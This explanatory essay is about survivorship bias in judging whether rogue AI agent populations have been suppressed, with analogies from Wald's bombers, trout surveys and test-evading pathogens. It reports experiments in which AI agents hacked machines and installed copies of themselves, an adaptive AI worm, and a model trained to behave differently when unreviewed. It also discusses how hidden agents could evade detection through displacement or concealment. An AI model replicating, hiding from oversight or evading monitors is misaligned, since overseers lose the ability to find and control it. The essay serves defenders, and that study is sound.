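# Survivorship bias in judging whether a rogue AI population has been suppressed

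## Rogue AI populations, detection counts and survivorship bias

Suppose a government agency has spent half a year finding and removing AI agents that run on other people's computers without permission. Its staff found 300 in January and six in June. The search is expensive and the staff have other work, so someone must decide whether to end it. The staff could have found only six in June because the agents have nearly died out, or because the agency had already removed the ones that were easy to find and most of the others are still running.

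Choosing between these readings requires statistical inference, which survivorship bias can distort. Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions about a whole group from the members that passed a filter, while ignoring the filter. Here the filter is the agency's own search. The agency has files on the agents it caught, but its decision depends on the ones it missed.

An AI agent here means a large language model inside software that lets it act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system as working in a loop: it plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. A rogue agent is an AI system running and acting without the authorisation or control of any responsible person or organisation. This definition doesn't depend on motive, so a self-copying program that its author released and can no longer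 steer is a rogue agent, whatever the author told it to do. The word "rogue" can suggest a machine in revolt, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute objects to it for roughly that reason. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says in Scientific American, commenting on agents that broke into systems during tests.

A rogue population is the set of all rogue agents in existence at a given time. Suppression means holding that population at a low level by continued removal, whereas eradication leaves none. The agency can stop work only after eradication, because continued removal is what keeps a suppressed population low.

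Two more terms are needed to state the problem exactly. The detection count is the number of distinct rogue agents that defenders find in a given period, so that an agent found twice counts once. Detectability is the probability that defenders find an existing agent in that period with a given search effort. If N agents exist and their average detectability is p, then

expected detection count = N × p

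If the agency finds 30% of existing agents each month, January's 300 detections correspond to about 1,000 agents and June's six to 20. But if detectability has dropped to 1% by June, either because the agency searches less or because the remaining agents are harder to find, the six detections correspond to 600 agents. The agency observes only the number of detections, so it cannot estimate the population, N, without separate information about detectability, p.

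### What Wald calculated

The standard illustration of survivorship bias comes from the Second World War. In the popular version, American officers saw that returning bombers had most of their damage in the fuselage and wanted to put armour there. The statistician Abraham Wald told them to armour the engines instead, because planes hit in the engines had not come home. *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, by the mathematician Bill Casselman, finds very little evidence for the most memorable parts of this story. Wald's memoranda are highly technical and give the military no advice. The story does have some basis, because Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis later wrote that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits. Wald produced a method for estimating something about aircraft that nobody could inspect, and that method is more useful to a defender than the anecdote.

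*A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980) reprints memoranda from about 1943, in which Wald started from the number of planes that took part in a mission and the number that returned with no hits, one hit, two hits and so on. Marc Mangel and Francisco Samaniego reused one of his examples in their 1984 account of this work, and Casselman takes the example from that account. In it, 400 planes set out and 380 came back. Of those 380, 320 had no hits, 32 had one, 20 had two, four had three, two had four and two had five. Nothing is known about the other 20 planes except that they are missing.

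Now assume that enemy fire brought down all 20, that chance variation is small enough to ignore, and that a plane survives each hit with the same probability q, however many hits it has already taken. Of the planes that took two hits, a fraction q² returned. So each plane that returned with two hits stands for 1/q² planes that took two hits. The same reasoning applies to the other groups, and the reconstructed groups must add up to the fleet that left:

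320 + 32/q + 20/q² + 4/q³ + 2/q⁴ + 2/q⁵ = 400

The only value of q between 0 and 1 that satisfies this is about 0.85, so a single hit brought a plane down about 15% of the time. Wald could calculate this figure without seeing any of the downed planes.

The assumption of a constant q is crude, and Wald relaxed it. Using a different set of invented data, he assumed only that each further hit cut the chance of surviving the next by between 10% and 20%. This weaker assumption gave ranges instead of single values, with a chance of between 84% and 97% of surviving one hit and between 9% and 15% of surviving five.

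The part of Wald's work closest to the legend deals with where the hits fell. In another hypothetical example, 359 of 400 planes return with 202 hits between them. The engines make up 27% of the surface area but have only 19% of these hits, while the fuselage has 35% of the area and 39% of the hits. Assuming that fire strikes each part in proportion to its area, Wald calculated that a hit on the engines downs a plane 39% of the time and a hit on the fuselage only 5% of the time.

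The conclusion depends on that assumption about where fire strikes, and Wald said explicitly that data from the returning planes could not establish it. If a plane has two areas and every hit on the returning planes is in the first, enemy fire may never strike the second area, or it may bring down every plane it strikes there. The damage records would be the same in both cases. Wald's solution was to use information from elsewhere, either from what was already known about the spread of the guns or from an experiment with dummy bullets.

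A defender who counts rogue agents faces the same ambiguity and is much worse off than Wald, because nobody keeps a register of the rogue agents that exist. Wald knew that 400 aircraft had left. Without that number, the equation above no longer determines q. If q is 1, the 380 returning planes were the whole fleet. If q is 0.5, the same 380 planes, with the same damage, are what remains of a fleet of 592, of which 212 went down. The agency's six detections in June, like the returning planes in this example, come from a population of unknown size.

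The comparison with Wald's bombers is imperfect because he could inspect the survivors, while defenders can examine only the agents they catch. Their records will therefore overrepresent whatever traits led to capture, and a profile of the "typical" rogue agent drawn from those records may fit the remaining ones badly. Unlike a bomber fleet, which does not grow between missions, agents that can copy themselves might replace in a week the number that defenders removed in a month.

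### Replication in the laboratory

Whether AI agents could do this was conjecture for some years. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, set out the danger in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as a threat from autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. In the detection equation, such agents can raise N between counts by acquiring computers, and may evade shutdown by lowering p.

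Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the first half. In each of their main runs, an agent had access to one machine, and a second machine on an isolated network ran a web application with a deliberate security flaw. They used a single prompt to instruct the agent to break into the second machine, extract login credentials and install a working language model there, along with the software that turns a model into an agent. No human intervened after that. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered queries.

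Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs (6%). Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 29 of 36 (81%), excluding four runs in which it refused the task. Opus had no access to its own weights, the numerical parameters that make up a model, so it installed those of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which anyone can download. The success rate therefore measures skill at breaking in and setting up a model, rather than at copying itself.

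The smaller open model Qwen3.6-27B is a better example of self-replication in the strict sense. It installed a working copy of itself in 16 of the 48 runs in which it did not refuse. In a separate demonstration, Air and colleagues started it once on a machine in Canada. Over 2 hours and 41 minutes, it copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in turn, with each new copy attacking the next target.

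Air and colleagues stress that the targets were weak. Each application had one simple flaw and none of the usual defences, such as a firewall or intrusion detection. Login credentials were stored in places where real websites rarely keep them. The prompt named the machine to attack, and that machine had graphics processors (GPUs) large enough to run the model. On the open internet, an agent would have to find such machines itself. Air and colleagues think this is probably the main bottleneck, but they did not test it. The Decoder reports a projection from this work of 13,000 copies within twelve hours, which the researchers call an upper limit. Because the projection assumes weak defences and a supply of known targets, it is a poor guide to how fast a real population would grow.

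A computer worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine, and an ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that used an open language model to work out a separate attack for each machine it met. The researchers released it 15 times, for seven days each time, on an isolated network of 33 machines seeded with common real-world vulnerabilities. On average it copied itself to 20.4 machines, or 61.8% of the network, and the longest line of descent reached seven generations. The worm also ran on stolen computing power. It installed the language model on captured machines with GPUs, and copies on weaker devices sent their queries to those machines.

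This last feature makes it less obvious what a detection count should include. If one captured GPU does the reasoning for ten small devices, defenders might record one agent or eleven. Removing the GPU might disable all eleven, or the ten devices might just search for another GPU. If the counting convention changes from month to month, the count can fall without any change in the population.

The researchers controlled every machine in both experiments, so they could observe the population's size directly instead of estimating it. The experiments show that N can grow under favourable conditions, but they provide almost no evidence about p. As a safety measure, Guan and colleagues gave their worm no instructions or tools for covering its tracks. A defender who measured detection rates against it would be testing on a worm that is unusually easy to detect.

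Outside experts disagree with Palisade about how visible such copying would be. Those interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* say that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably produce a lot of suspicious traffic. Air and colleagues accept that defenders could look for large transfers and unusual GPU use. But they reply that their agents moved the files by several methods, that large model transfers are routine wherever people do machine learning, and that a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to set up, while the median company takes ten days to detect an intrusion. Both sides could well be right about different places, since a transfer that would stand out in an accountant's office may pass unnoticed in a data centre that moves models all day. If so, the detectability of rogue agents varies by location,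 and the average that enters the equation depends on where the agents are.

### Whether such a population exists

As of September 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed a self-sustaining rogue population, meaning one that replaces its losses by copying itself onto computers it has obtained. In May a security expert told Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* that, as far as he knew, nobody had done this in the wild with locally run language models. According to Air and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempt at self-replication in its evaluations, although the success rate of the models it tested rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Large rogue populations appear in forecasts written as fiction. The rogue-replication version of *AI 2027*, for instance, has about 100,000 agents running by November 2026, but this figure is not based on a count of real agents.

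Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers traced likely unauthorised agent activity to at least 14 websites in September 2026. Much of it lacked independent confirmation, and messages on a website do not show that their senders can reproduce.

The agency in the example, with its counts of 300 and six, is therefore hypothetical, and methods for interpreting a decline in rogue agents are being worked out before they are needed. No real campaign has yet produced a series of monthly counts to test them on, so the evidence has to come largely from people who count other things that are hard to find, such as infections, wild animals and hijacked computers. The work is still worth doing early, because a defender who did not measure detectability in January, when agents were plentiful, will have trouble reconstructing it in June.

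The statement that no rogue AI population has been confirmed is a detection count of zero. How reassuring it is depends on the probability that a small population would have been detected by now, and there is no good estimate of that probability.

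## Why fewer detections need not mean fewer agents

The equation linking the agency's detection count to the population holds even when agents differ widely in how easy they are to find. Suppose one agent has a probability p₁ of turning up in this month's search, the next has a probability p₂, and so on for all N of them. The expected count is the sum of these probabilities, and any sum equals the number of terms times their average:

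expected detection count = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N = N × average detectability

This identity is true by arithmetic alone. Counting for longer doesn't help the agency, because each month adds one count and two new unknowns, the population and its average detectability. After six months, the agency has six equations in twelve unknowns. Any population curve that never drops below the count, whether rising, falling or flat, would fit the counts perfectly with some series of detectabilities.

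The usual way to estimate the change in population from detections is to assume that detectability stayed constant. Under that assumption, the agency's fall from 300 detections to six means that the population fell by 98%. Anyone who captions a chart of monthly detections "rogue agents down 98%" has made this assumption, often without noticing. It is a substantive claim about both the agents and the search, and it needs its own evidence.

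### Five causes of a fall

The best explanation to hope for is a real decline in N. Removal may have caused it, or the agents may have run out of money for computing power.

The agency may also have searched less, for example because an analyst went on leave, a cloud provider stopped forwarding abuse reports, or a software update broke a detector. Every agent that the missing search would have covered is then less likely to be detected, even though it is operating as before.

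Displacement moves activity from a place that defenders watch to one that they don't. The agents that moved still belong to N, but their detectability is now close to zero. For example, agents might move from rented cloud servers to privately held machines. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems beyond human control, concludes that less of an agent is visible from outside as it moves from cloud hosting to fully local hosting.

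In selective removal, defenders remove the conspicuous agents first, so average detectability falls even though no agent changes. In the same way, the average height of a class falls when its tallest pupils leave. In adaptive concealment, the agents or their descendants change their behaviour and become harder to find. Whether this happens in practice is an empirical question, but a monthly count of detections would look the same with or without it.

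The agency needs to know why detections fell because each cause has a different remedy. If it cut its search effort, it can hire the analyst back. If the agents were displaced, it needs to search elsewhere. After selective removal, it needs a detector that finds the agents its old one missed, and that detector should keep working. Under adaptive concealment, a new detector may also become less useful as agents adjust to it. Several causes can operate at once, and selective removal nearly always comes with some real decline because the conspicuous agents are gone.

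### A population that grows while its count falls

An invented example isolates the effect of selective removal. A population starts with 900 conspicuous agents and 100 inconspicuous ones. Each month, the agency finds and removes 50% of the conspicuous agents and 2% of the inconspicuous ones. The number left in each group then grows by 10% through copying before the next month's search. Each copy is as easy to find as its original, and search effort stays constant.

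| Month | Expected count | Conspicuous agents | Inconspicuous agents | All agents | Average detectability | All agents, if detectability had stayed at 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 452 | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 45% | 1,000 |
| 3 | 138 | 272 | 116 | 388 | 36% | 306 |
| 5 | 43.9 | 82 | 135 | 217 | 20% | 97 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 25 | 157 | 182 | 8.6% | 35 |
| 9 | 7.4 | 8 | 182 | 190 | 3.9% | 16 |
| 12 | 5.2 | 1 | 228 | 230 | 2.3% | 11 |

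For the first half-year the agency is right that the population is shrinking, but it overestimates the decline. By month 7 the detection count has fallen 97% and the population 82%. Between months 7 and 12 the count falls by another two-thirds, while the population grows by a quarter, from 182 to 230. An analyst who assumed constant detectability would report 11 remaining agents in month 12, about a twentieth of the true number.

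If the agency finds a fraction p of some type of agent each month, the number of that type is multiplied by (1 − p) × 1.1. The number falls only if p is above 1/11, or about 9.1%. Conspicuous agents are far above this threshold and inconspicuous ones far below it, so the number of inconspicuous agents was growing from the first day. The whole population starts to grow in month 7, when average detectability drops below 9.1%.

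The count reaches its lowest point in month 12 and then rises slowly. If nothing changes, the population passes 1,000 again in month 32. The agency will then find about 20 agents a month, compared with 452 when the population was last that size.

Average detectability would fall from 45% to 2.3% even without growth, because growth multiplied both types of agent equally and left their proportions unchanged. Without growth, about 80 agents would remain in month 12, and the agency would find roughly two of them. The population recovers only if inconspicuous agents grow by more than about 2% a month, because below that rate even a 2% chance of detection would shrink their numbers. Staying hidden may well slow their copying, for instance if they must avoid large file transfers, but to prevent a recovery it would have to cut their growth from the assumed 10% a month to about 2%.

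One warning sign a careful agency might notice is that the decline slows. The count falls by about 45% a month at first but by only 3% between months 11 and 12, whereas a uniform population under constant removal would keep falling at the same rate. However, the slowdown becomes obvious only once the counts are tiny. With an expected count of 5.2, chance alone would put about one month in four below three or above seven, if agents are found independently. New arrivals from elsewhere could also cause the slowdown.

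The other sign is that a growing share of the detected agents are inconspicuous: under 1% in month 1, 20% in month 7 and 88% in month 12. The agency can see this shift if it can tell how well hidden each captured agent was. A decline that hit all agents equally would not produce it. But the staff could easily conclude that the agents are learning, even though none of them has learned anything in this example.

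### Frailty

Demographers met the same problem in death rates. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) studies groups whose members leave at different rates, whether by dying, divorcing or, for released prisoners, returning to crime. The hazard rate is the rate at which the remaining members leave. Here, an agent leaves when defenders find and remove it.

Take two subgroups with hazards μ₁ and μ₂, and let π(t) be the first subgroup's share of those still present at time t. An observer who cannot tell the subgroups apart measures

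μ̄(t) = π(t) × μ₁ + [1 − π(t)] × μ₂

If the first subgroup leaves faster, its share of those remaining, π(t), shrinks and the measured hazard moves towards the second subgroup's hazard, μ₂. In Vaupel and Yashin's first illustration, the group initially consists of 80% with a hazard of 0.06 and 20% with a hazard of 0.01. The measured hazard falls from 0.05 to about 0.014 by time 75, although each subgroup's hazard stays constant.

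Released prisoners reoffend less often the longer they have been out. Each of them may gradually settle down, but Vaupel and Yashin point out that the pattern could equally come from two fixed groups, the reformed and the incorrigible, if the incorrigible drop out of the data as they reoffend.

Their example of oil exploration is closer to the agency's position because it involves a search. Over the previous century, finding a given amount of oil had taken more and more drilling, although geologists had not become less competent. The biggest and most accessible fields tend to be found first, and this selection can outweigh any improvement in geologists' skill. An agency with ever better detectors could likewise find fewer agents per hour of searching. Vaupel and Yashin state a related result for mortality in *The Deviant Dynamics*, that death rates rise faster for individuals than for the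 cohort an observer measures. Similarly, if better detectors make each agent easier to find, the average ease of finding the remaining agents will rise by less, and selection may cancel the rise altogether.

Randomising a trial does not prevent this mistake. Vaupel and Yashin imagine a treatment that helps only frail people. Its measured benefit shrinks over time because the frail die off in both arms, and a naive experimenter concludes that the treatment is wearing off. Suppose the agency installs a new detector in half of all data centres, chosen at random, and it improves the detection only of conspicuous agents. The equipped centres catch more agents at first, but the advantage disappears as conspicuous agents run out everywhere. It can even reverse for a while, because the equipped centres run out first. The staff would probably conclude, mistakenly, that the agents had learned to evade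 the detector.

Real agents would hardly come in exactly two kinds. Statisticians handle a continuous spread with a frailty model, in which each individual has its own multiplier Z on a common hazard λ. Z averages 1 in the starting population and has variance σ², so σ² measures how much individuals differ. The fraction still present at time t is the average of e^(−Zλt). If Z follows a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities, this fraction is (1 + σ²λt)^(−1/σ²), and the average hazard among those still present is

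μ̄(t) = λ / (1 + σ²λt)

If λ is 0.6 a month and all agents are alike (σ² = 0), the search finds 45% of them in the first month and the average hazard stays at 0.6. With σ² = 1, the average hazard falls to 0.08 after eleven months, and with σ² = 4 it falls to 0.02. When t is large, the formula is close to 1/(σ²t), which does not depend on λ. So late in a long search, the average hazard of the remaining agents depends on how varied the population was and how long the search has lasted, and hardly at all on how intense the search was.

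The gamma distribution is chosen for convenience, though, and that choice matters most where evidence is weakest. The distribution always includes some agents with multipliers close to zero, so if all agents keep growing at the same positive rate, the model guarantees an eventual recovery. Nobody could use the detection records to check whether these agents exist, because they would almost never appear there. A different distribution might fit the same counts about as well without including any such agents. Vaupel and Yashin do show that an analyst can estimate the mix of two subgroups from the times at which members leave, if other studies have already supplied each subgroup's hazard. For rogue agents, those other studies would have to measure detectability directly.

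### Correcting for effort

Fisheries scientists use the same identity with search effort written into it:

catch = catchability × effort × stock

In a fishery, effort might be measured in days at sea, and catchability is the fraction of the stock that one unit of effort takes. Catch divided by effort gives catch per unit effort, the standard index of how many fish there are. The agency's equivalent might be detections per hour of searching or per thousand servers scanned.

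Correcting for search effort deals with one of the five causes. This matters because managers are tempted to cut the search when counts are low. Suppose the agency halves its effort in month 8 of the invented example, and this halves every agent's detectability. The expected count would be 5.1 instead of 10.2. That is a fall of two-thirds from month 7, which would look like further proof that the cut was safe. Adjusted for the reduced effort, the expected count would still be 10.2.

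The Loss of Control Observatory, a British project that tracks AI systems misbehaving in ordinary use, shows how hard it can be to measure search effort. Its count of incidents was rising, but a rising count depends on search effort just as a falling one does. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) describe in *Scheming in the wild* how they produced the count. Between October 2025 and March 2026 they collected 3,391,950 posts from the social network X that matched their search terms and contained an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant posts, which left 183,420. A stronger model then scored these from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence. Of the 895 that scored at least 5, many described the same events, and merging them left 698 incidents. These involved systems that people had deployed and were using, such as coding assistants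 that deleted files against instructions, so the total is not a count of rogue agents.

The Observatory found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, so incidents per thousand posts rose from 2.1 to 6.0. If the number of posts is a proxy for search effort, more people looking and posting could account for some of the increase in incidents, but a nearly threefold rise remains after adjusting for it.

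Correcting for the number of posts could be wrong in either direction. People post about misbehaving AI because it has misbehaved, whereas a fishing fleet's days at sea don't depend on how many fish it caught that day. More real incidents therefore lead to more posts, and dividing by the number of posts removes part of a real increase. Users may also have become better at documenting such behaviour with screenshots, which would raise the number of incidents per post even if AI systems behaved the same. Shaffer Shane and colleagues name more capable models, wider use of agents and changed reporting habits as possible causes. They also lack a denominator, the total number of interactions in which a system could have misbehaved, and they searched only X.

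The Observatory's later figures seem to include a fall. According to the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), the Observatory recorded over 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly double the number for June. June's count was therefore well below the 319 recorded in the month to 12 March, if the Observatory was still counting in the same way. Without knowing how many posts the Observatory had searched, few people would conclude that AI systems behaved much better in June.

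### What trout streams show about removal estimates

Dividing detections by search effort does not correct for selective removal. The agency in the invented example searched equally hard every month, so its catch per unit effort fell by 99% over the year, just as its count did, while the population fell by 77%. Fisheries scientists call it hyperdepletion when catch per unit effort drops faster than the stock. This can happen when boats fish out the accessible part of a stock first. In the reverse pattern, hyperstability, catches stay steady while the stock collapses, for example because the remaining fish gather where the boats already go. A steady count of rogue agents therefore does not prove that the population is steady.

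Biologists can estimate catchability from catches alone by fishing the same stretch of water several times without returning the fish. If there are N fish at the start and each pass takes the same fraction p of those still present, the first catch is pN and the second is p(1 − p)N. The ratio of the second to the first is 1 − p, which gives p, and dividing the first catch by p gives N. Each catch depends on two unknowns, p and the number of fish present, and assuming that p stays constant makes it possible to solve for both. Hanks et al. (2018) list the conditions: a closed population, individuals that are equally easy to catch, and constant effort and catchability from pass to pass.

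Suppose the agency in the example tries this and correctly allows for 10% growth. From its first two counts, it would estimate a detectability of 50% and a starting population of 908, close to the true 1,000. But from the counts for months 6 and 7, when it is starting to think about stopping, it would estimate a month 6 population of 57, far below the true 191.

Peterson, Thurow and Guzevich (2004), in *An Evaluation of Multipass Electrofishing for Estimating the Abundance of Stream-Dwelling Salmonids*, tested estimates from repeated electrofishing against known numbers of fish. Electrofishing uses an electric current in the water to make fish easy to catch. At 43 sites in Idaho and Montana, they closed off about 100 metres of stream with nets, caught trout, clipped a fin on each and put them back. One to three days later they made at least three electrofishing passes through the section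 without returning any fish. Because they knew how many marked trout were in the water, they could calculate directly what fraction each pass caught.

The first pass caught 28% of the marked fish on average, and the fraction then fell by a factor of about 1.7 with each pass. The removal method did not detect most of this decline. It implied that three passes had caught 86% of the bull trout and 83% of the cutthroat trout, which was 46 and 30 percentage points too high, respectively. On average, there were about 1.9 times as many fish as the method estimated. The error was largest for the smallest bull trout, where three passes caught 19.5% of the marked fish but the method implied 93%.

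Handling might have made the marked fish unusually wary, in which case the true catch rate was higher than it looked. Peterson and colleagues tested for this by varying the recovery time and found no sign of it. The true rate could also be lower than it looked, because the researchers had already caught every marked fish once, and such fish may be easier to catch than the rest.

A standard goodness-of-fit test, which checks whether the catches match the model's predictions, usually failed to detect the error. It rejected only 12% of the estimates for bull trout and 22% of those for cutthroat trout. At sites with four or more passes, Peterson and colleagues used an estimator that allows the catch rate to change between passes. Extra passes reduced the error for bull trout but did not eliminate it. In their simulations, the estimates were nearly unbiased only when the first pass caught more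 than about 35% of the fish and the catch rate fell by a factor of less than 1.1 from one pass to the next.

The size of the error varies by setting. *Accuracy of Removal Electrofishing Estimates of Trout Abundance in Streams* reports a later test in southern Idaho where the error was much smaller, though still an underestimate. The catch rate for larger trout fell from 58% on the first pass to 18% on the fourth, and the method underestimated the number of larger trout by 17% to 25% and of smaller ones by 27% to 37%.

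A method that undercounts can still show a trend if its error is constant. In the streams, the error for bull trout grew with the width and depth of the stream and with the extent of undercut banks, where fish can shelter. Peterson and colleagues warn that a biologist relying on removal estimates could conclude that undercut banks don't matter to bull trout, or even harm them. A defender could make the same mistake by comparing estimates across hosting companies and moving staff away from the companies where agents hide best.

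The reason the catch rate fell is less clear. The trout left after the first pass may have been deep under the bank all along, or they may have fled there when the current came on. Peterson and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because the decline was fairly consistent across species and sizes. But fish of the same species and size can differ in where they shelter, so selective removal may also have contributed.

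## Whether removing agents leaves survivors that are harder to find

Peterson's team finished its survey before any of the uncaught trout could breed, but rogue agents may copy themselves between searches. If the agents that escape are hard to find, and their copies are too, a removal campaign could produce a population that its detectors miss.

The argument that this will happen has four premises:

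1. Agents differ in detectability.
2. Copies inherit the detectability of their originals.
3. Defenders remove conspicuous agents faster than inconspicuous ones.
4. Inconspicuous agents copy themselves fast enough to replace their losses.

Removing conspicuous agents at a higher rate leaves survivors that are harder to find on average, even if the population isn't growing and agents don't pass on their traits. But those survivors could be dying out. A hidden population lasts only if its members replace their losses and enough of the replacements are also hard to find.

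### How much copies of one model differ

The main reason to doubt that agents differ much is that copies of an agent can have identical weights. Bacteria vary because copying DNA introduces errors, but a computer can copy a file exactly and check the result. A population descended from one agent could therefore be far more uniform than any population of bacteria, and a detector that finds one copy might find nearly all of them.

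But an agent's behaviour depends only partly on its weights, and can change a great deal with its instructions. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a small language model that researchers trained to warn users of clear dangers in their requests, except when its instructions indicated that nobody would review the answers. The same weights produced warnings under other instructions and none under those. The researchers built in this behaviour deliberately, so the example shows only that such variation is possible.

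Copies also differ in their memory and hosts. Two copies that have each run for a month will have different notes on what worked. A copy on a closely monitored server is easier to find than one on a forgotten machine.

### What a copy inherits

An agent can copy its weights, instructions and memory files exactly, but it cannot copy its host. Sometimes it doesn't copy its weights either, as when Claude Opus installed a different model in Palisade's experiment. So a trait that makes an agent hard to find may be passed on almost perfectly or hardly at all, depending on the trait.

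The two-type example shows how much inheritance matters. With full inheritance, the number of inconspicuous agents rises by 7.8% a month. Suppose instead that removal and growth rates stay the same, but detectability depends entirely on the host, copies land on hosts at random, and one host in ten is inconspicuous. Most copies of an inconspicuous agent are then conspicuous, and the agency soon removes them. The population eventually declines by about 0.9% a month, and average detectability levels off near 10% instead of 2%.

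Under these assumptions, the population would sustain itself only if more than about 19% of copies landed on inconspicuous hosts. An agent that picked its targets carefully could achieve that. Its copies would then inherit this habit, so inheritance would matter again, in a different form.

### When removal is selective

Defenders find conspicuous agents faster by definition, but they don't always remove the ones they find. They may leave an agent running to study it, or be unable to shut it down because its server is in a country whose authorities don't answer their requests.

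Some measures also remove agents regardless of how well they hide. If every agent depends on stolen accounts with one company that sells access to a model, the company can stop them all by closing the accounts. Any survivors of a campaign that relied on such measures would be no harder to find than the original agents.

### The cost of stealth

If defenders remove a fraction p of some type of agent each month and the rest then grow by a fraction g, the type persists only if

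g > p / (1 − p)

If 2% of a type is removed each month, the remaining agents must grow in number by more than about 2.04% a month for the type to increase. The figure is slightly above 2% because only the remaining 98% can make copies. If 10% is removed, they must grow by more than 11.1%, and if 50% is removed, they must more than double.

Staying hidden could well push an agent below this threshold, for instance if it has to avoid monitored machines or sit idle while the owner is using the computer. Suppose these precautions cut the growth of inconspicuous agents from 10% a month to 1%. Their numbers then shrink by about 1% a month, while the number of conspicuous agents still shrinks by 45%. Average detectability falls almost exactly as it did with 10% growth, even though the whole population is now dying out. The agency therefore can't tell from harder-to-find survivors alone whether the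 population will recover. The decline would also be slow, since inconspicuous agents would take more than five years to halve in number.

Nobody has measured how much hiding hinders rogue agents. Doctors have found two infections that escaped the usual tests. In both cases a positive test led to treatment, so testing helped remove the infections it could detect.

### The chlamydia variant that two tests missed

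In 2006, Ripa and Nilsson noticed that detected chlamydia cases had unexpectedly fallen by 25% in Halland County, Sweden. *Towards Multitarget Testing in Molecular Microbiology* describes how they ran samples through both their usual test and one that looks for a different piece of the bacterium's DNA. In 13% of the samples, only the second test found chlamydia. The bacteria in these samples had lost a stretch of 377 DNA letters that included the piece the usual test looked for.

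Two widely used tests, from Abbott and Roche, had this blind spot. A test from Becton Dickinson looked elsewhere in the DNA and found the variant normally. Swedish counties had chosen their tests before anyone knew about the variant, so they formed an accidental experiment. Herrmann, Törner and colleagues (2008), in *Emergence and Spread of Chlamydia trachomatis Variant, Sweden*, compared positive results in the first six months of three successive years:

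| Test used in the county | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott or Roche | 11,721 of 150,080 (7.8%) | 11,111 of 147,311 (7.5%) | 10,236 of 152,960 (6.7%) |
| Becton Dickinson | 4,262 of 54,260 (7.9%) | 5,220 of 66,728 (7.8%) | 3,363 of 43,189 (7.8%) |

Case counts alone would have led people to suspect the wrong counties. Between 2005 and 2006, cases fell by 36% where the test worked and by just 8% where it was failing, but the counties with the working test had also carried out 35% fewer tests. Dividing cases by the number of tests corrects for this, and the share of positive results then falls only in the counties using the failing Abbott and Roche tests. The failure was visible only because other counties used a different test. If all of Sweden had used the Abbott test, the same figures would have looked like a modest success against chlamydia.

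Herrmann and colleagues then ran additional tests on positive samples collected from 12 counties in late 2006 and early 2007. The variant made up 20% to 64% of infections in the eight counties that had used Abbott or Roche tests, and 7% to 19% in the four that had used Becton Dickinson's. This is the pattern we would expect from selective removal, because doctors treated ordinary chlamydia everywhere but treated the variant reliably only where the test could detect it.

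The gap may have other causes. The variant may have started in a county that happened to use a failing test. Herrmann and colleagues suspect that it had been present longest in Dalarna, the county where it reached 64%, and they could not rule out that it also spreads better than ordinary strains. These possibilities less easily explain why the ranges for the two groups of counties don't overlap.

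Of 48 variant specimens, 46 were identical at every gene the researchers examined. This suggests that one mutant had recently lost the crucial stretch of DNA and multiplied, not that the bacteria had adjusted to the tests. In 2019 another variant went undetected by a different test, Aptima Combo 2, because of a change to a single DNA letter. *The ‘Finnish new variant of Chlamydia trachomatis’ escaping detection* found that variant widespread in Norway.

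Herrmann and colleagues cite one estimate that about 8,000 chlamydia cases in Sweden went undetected in 2006. After laboratories changed their methods, reported cases rose from 32,555 in 2006 to 47,099 in 2007. *Repeat infection with Chlamydia trachomatis* describes this 45% rise as a catch-up effect. A defender who installs a better detector should expect a similar jump as it finds agents that have been running unnoticed for months, and would be wrong to read that jump as sudden growth.

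### Malaria parasites without the tested protein

Most rapid tests for *Plasmodium falciparum*, the parasite that causes most malaria deaths, detect a protein called HRP2 in blood. Some parasites have lost the hrp2 gene and no longer make the protein. If health workers give malaria drugs only to patients who test positive, these parasites survive.

Eritrea introduced rapid malaria tests in 2006. In 2014 its malaria programme began to receive reports of patients who tested negative although a microscope showed parasites in their blood. Berhane, Anderson and colleagues (2018), in *Major Threat to Malaria Control Programs by Plasmodium falciparum*, examined 50 patients with confirmed infections at two hospitals in March 2016. The rapid test, which detects the protein HRP2, missed 31 of them (62%). All 31 had parasites without the gene for HRP2, while the other 19 had parasites with the gene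 and tested positive. The two groups had broadly similar numbers of parasites in their blood, so light infections do not explain the misses. The 62% is not a national average, because the hospitals were in a region known for failed tests.

The parasites without hrp2 were genetically much more alike than the others, and nearly all belonged to one cluster of close relatives. Berhane and colleagues conclude that a few ancestors had multiplied, probably because the tests missed them and they went untreated. The researchers had no older samples, so they could not follow the rise over time.

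Feleke, Reichert and colleagues found similar evidence in Ethiopia, where they enrolled 12,572 people with symptoms at 108 health facilities in 2017 and 2018 (*Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia*, 2021). They estimated that HRP2 tests would miss 9.7% of falciparum cases because of the deletion, ranging from 1.1% in Gambella to 14.9% in Tigray.

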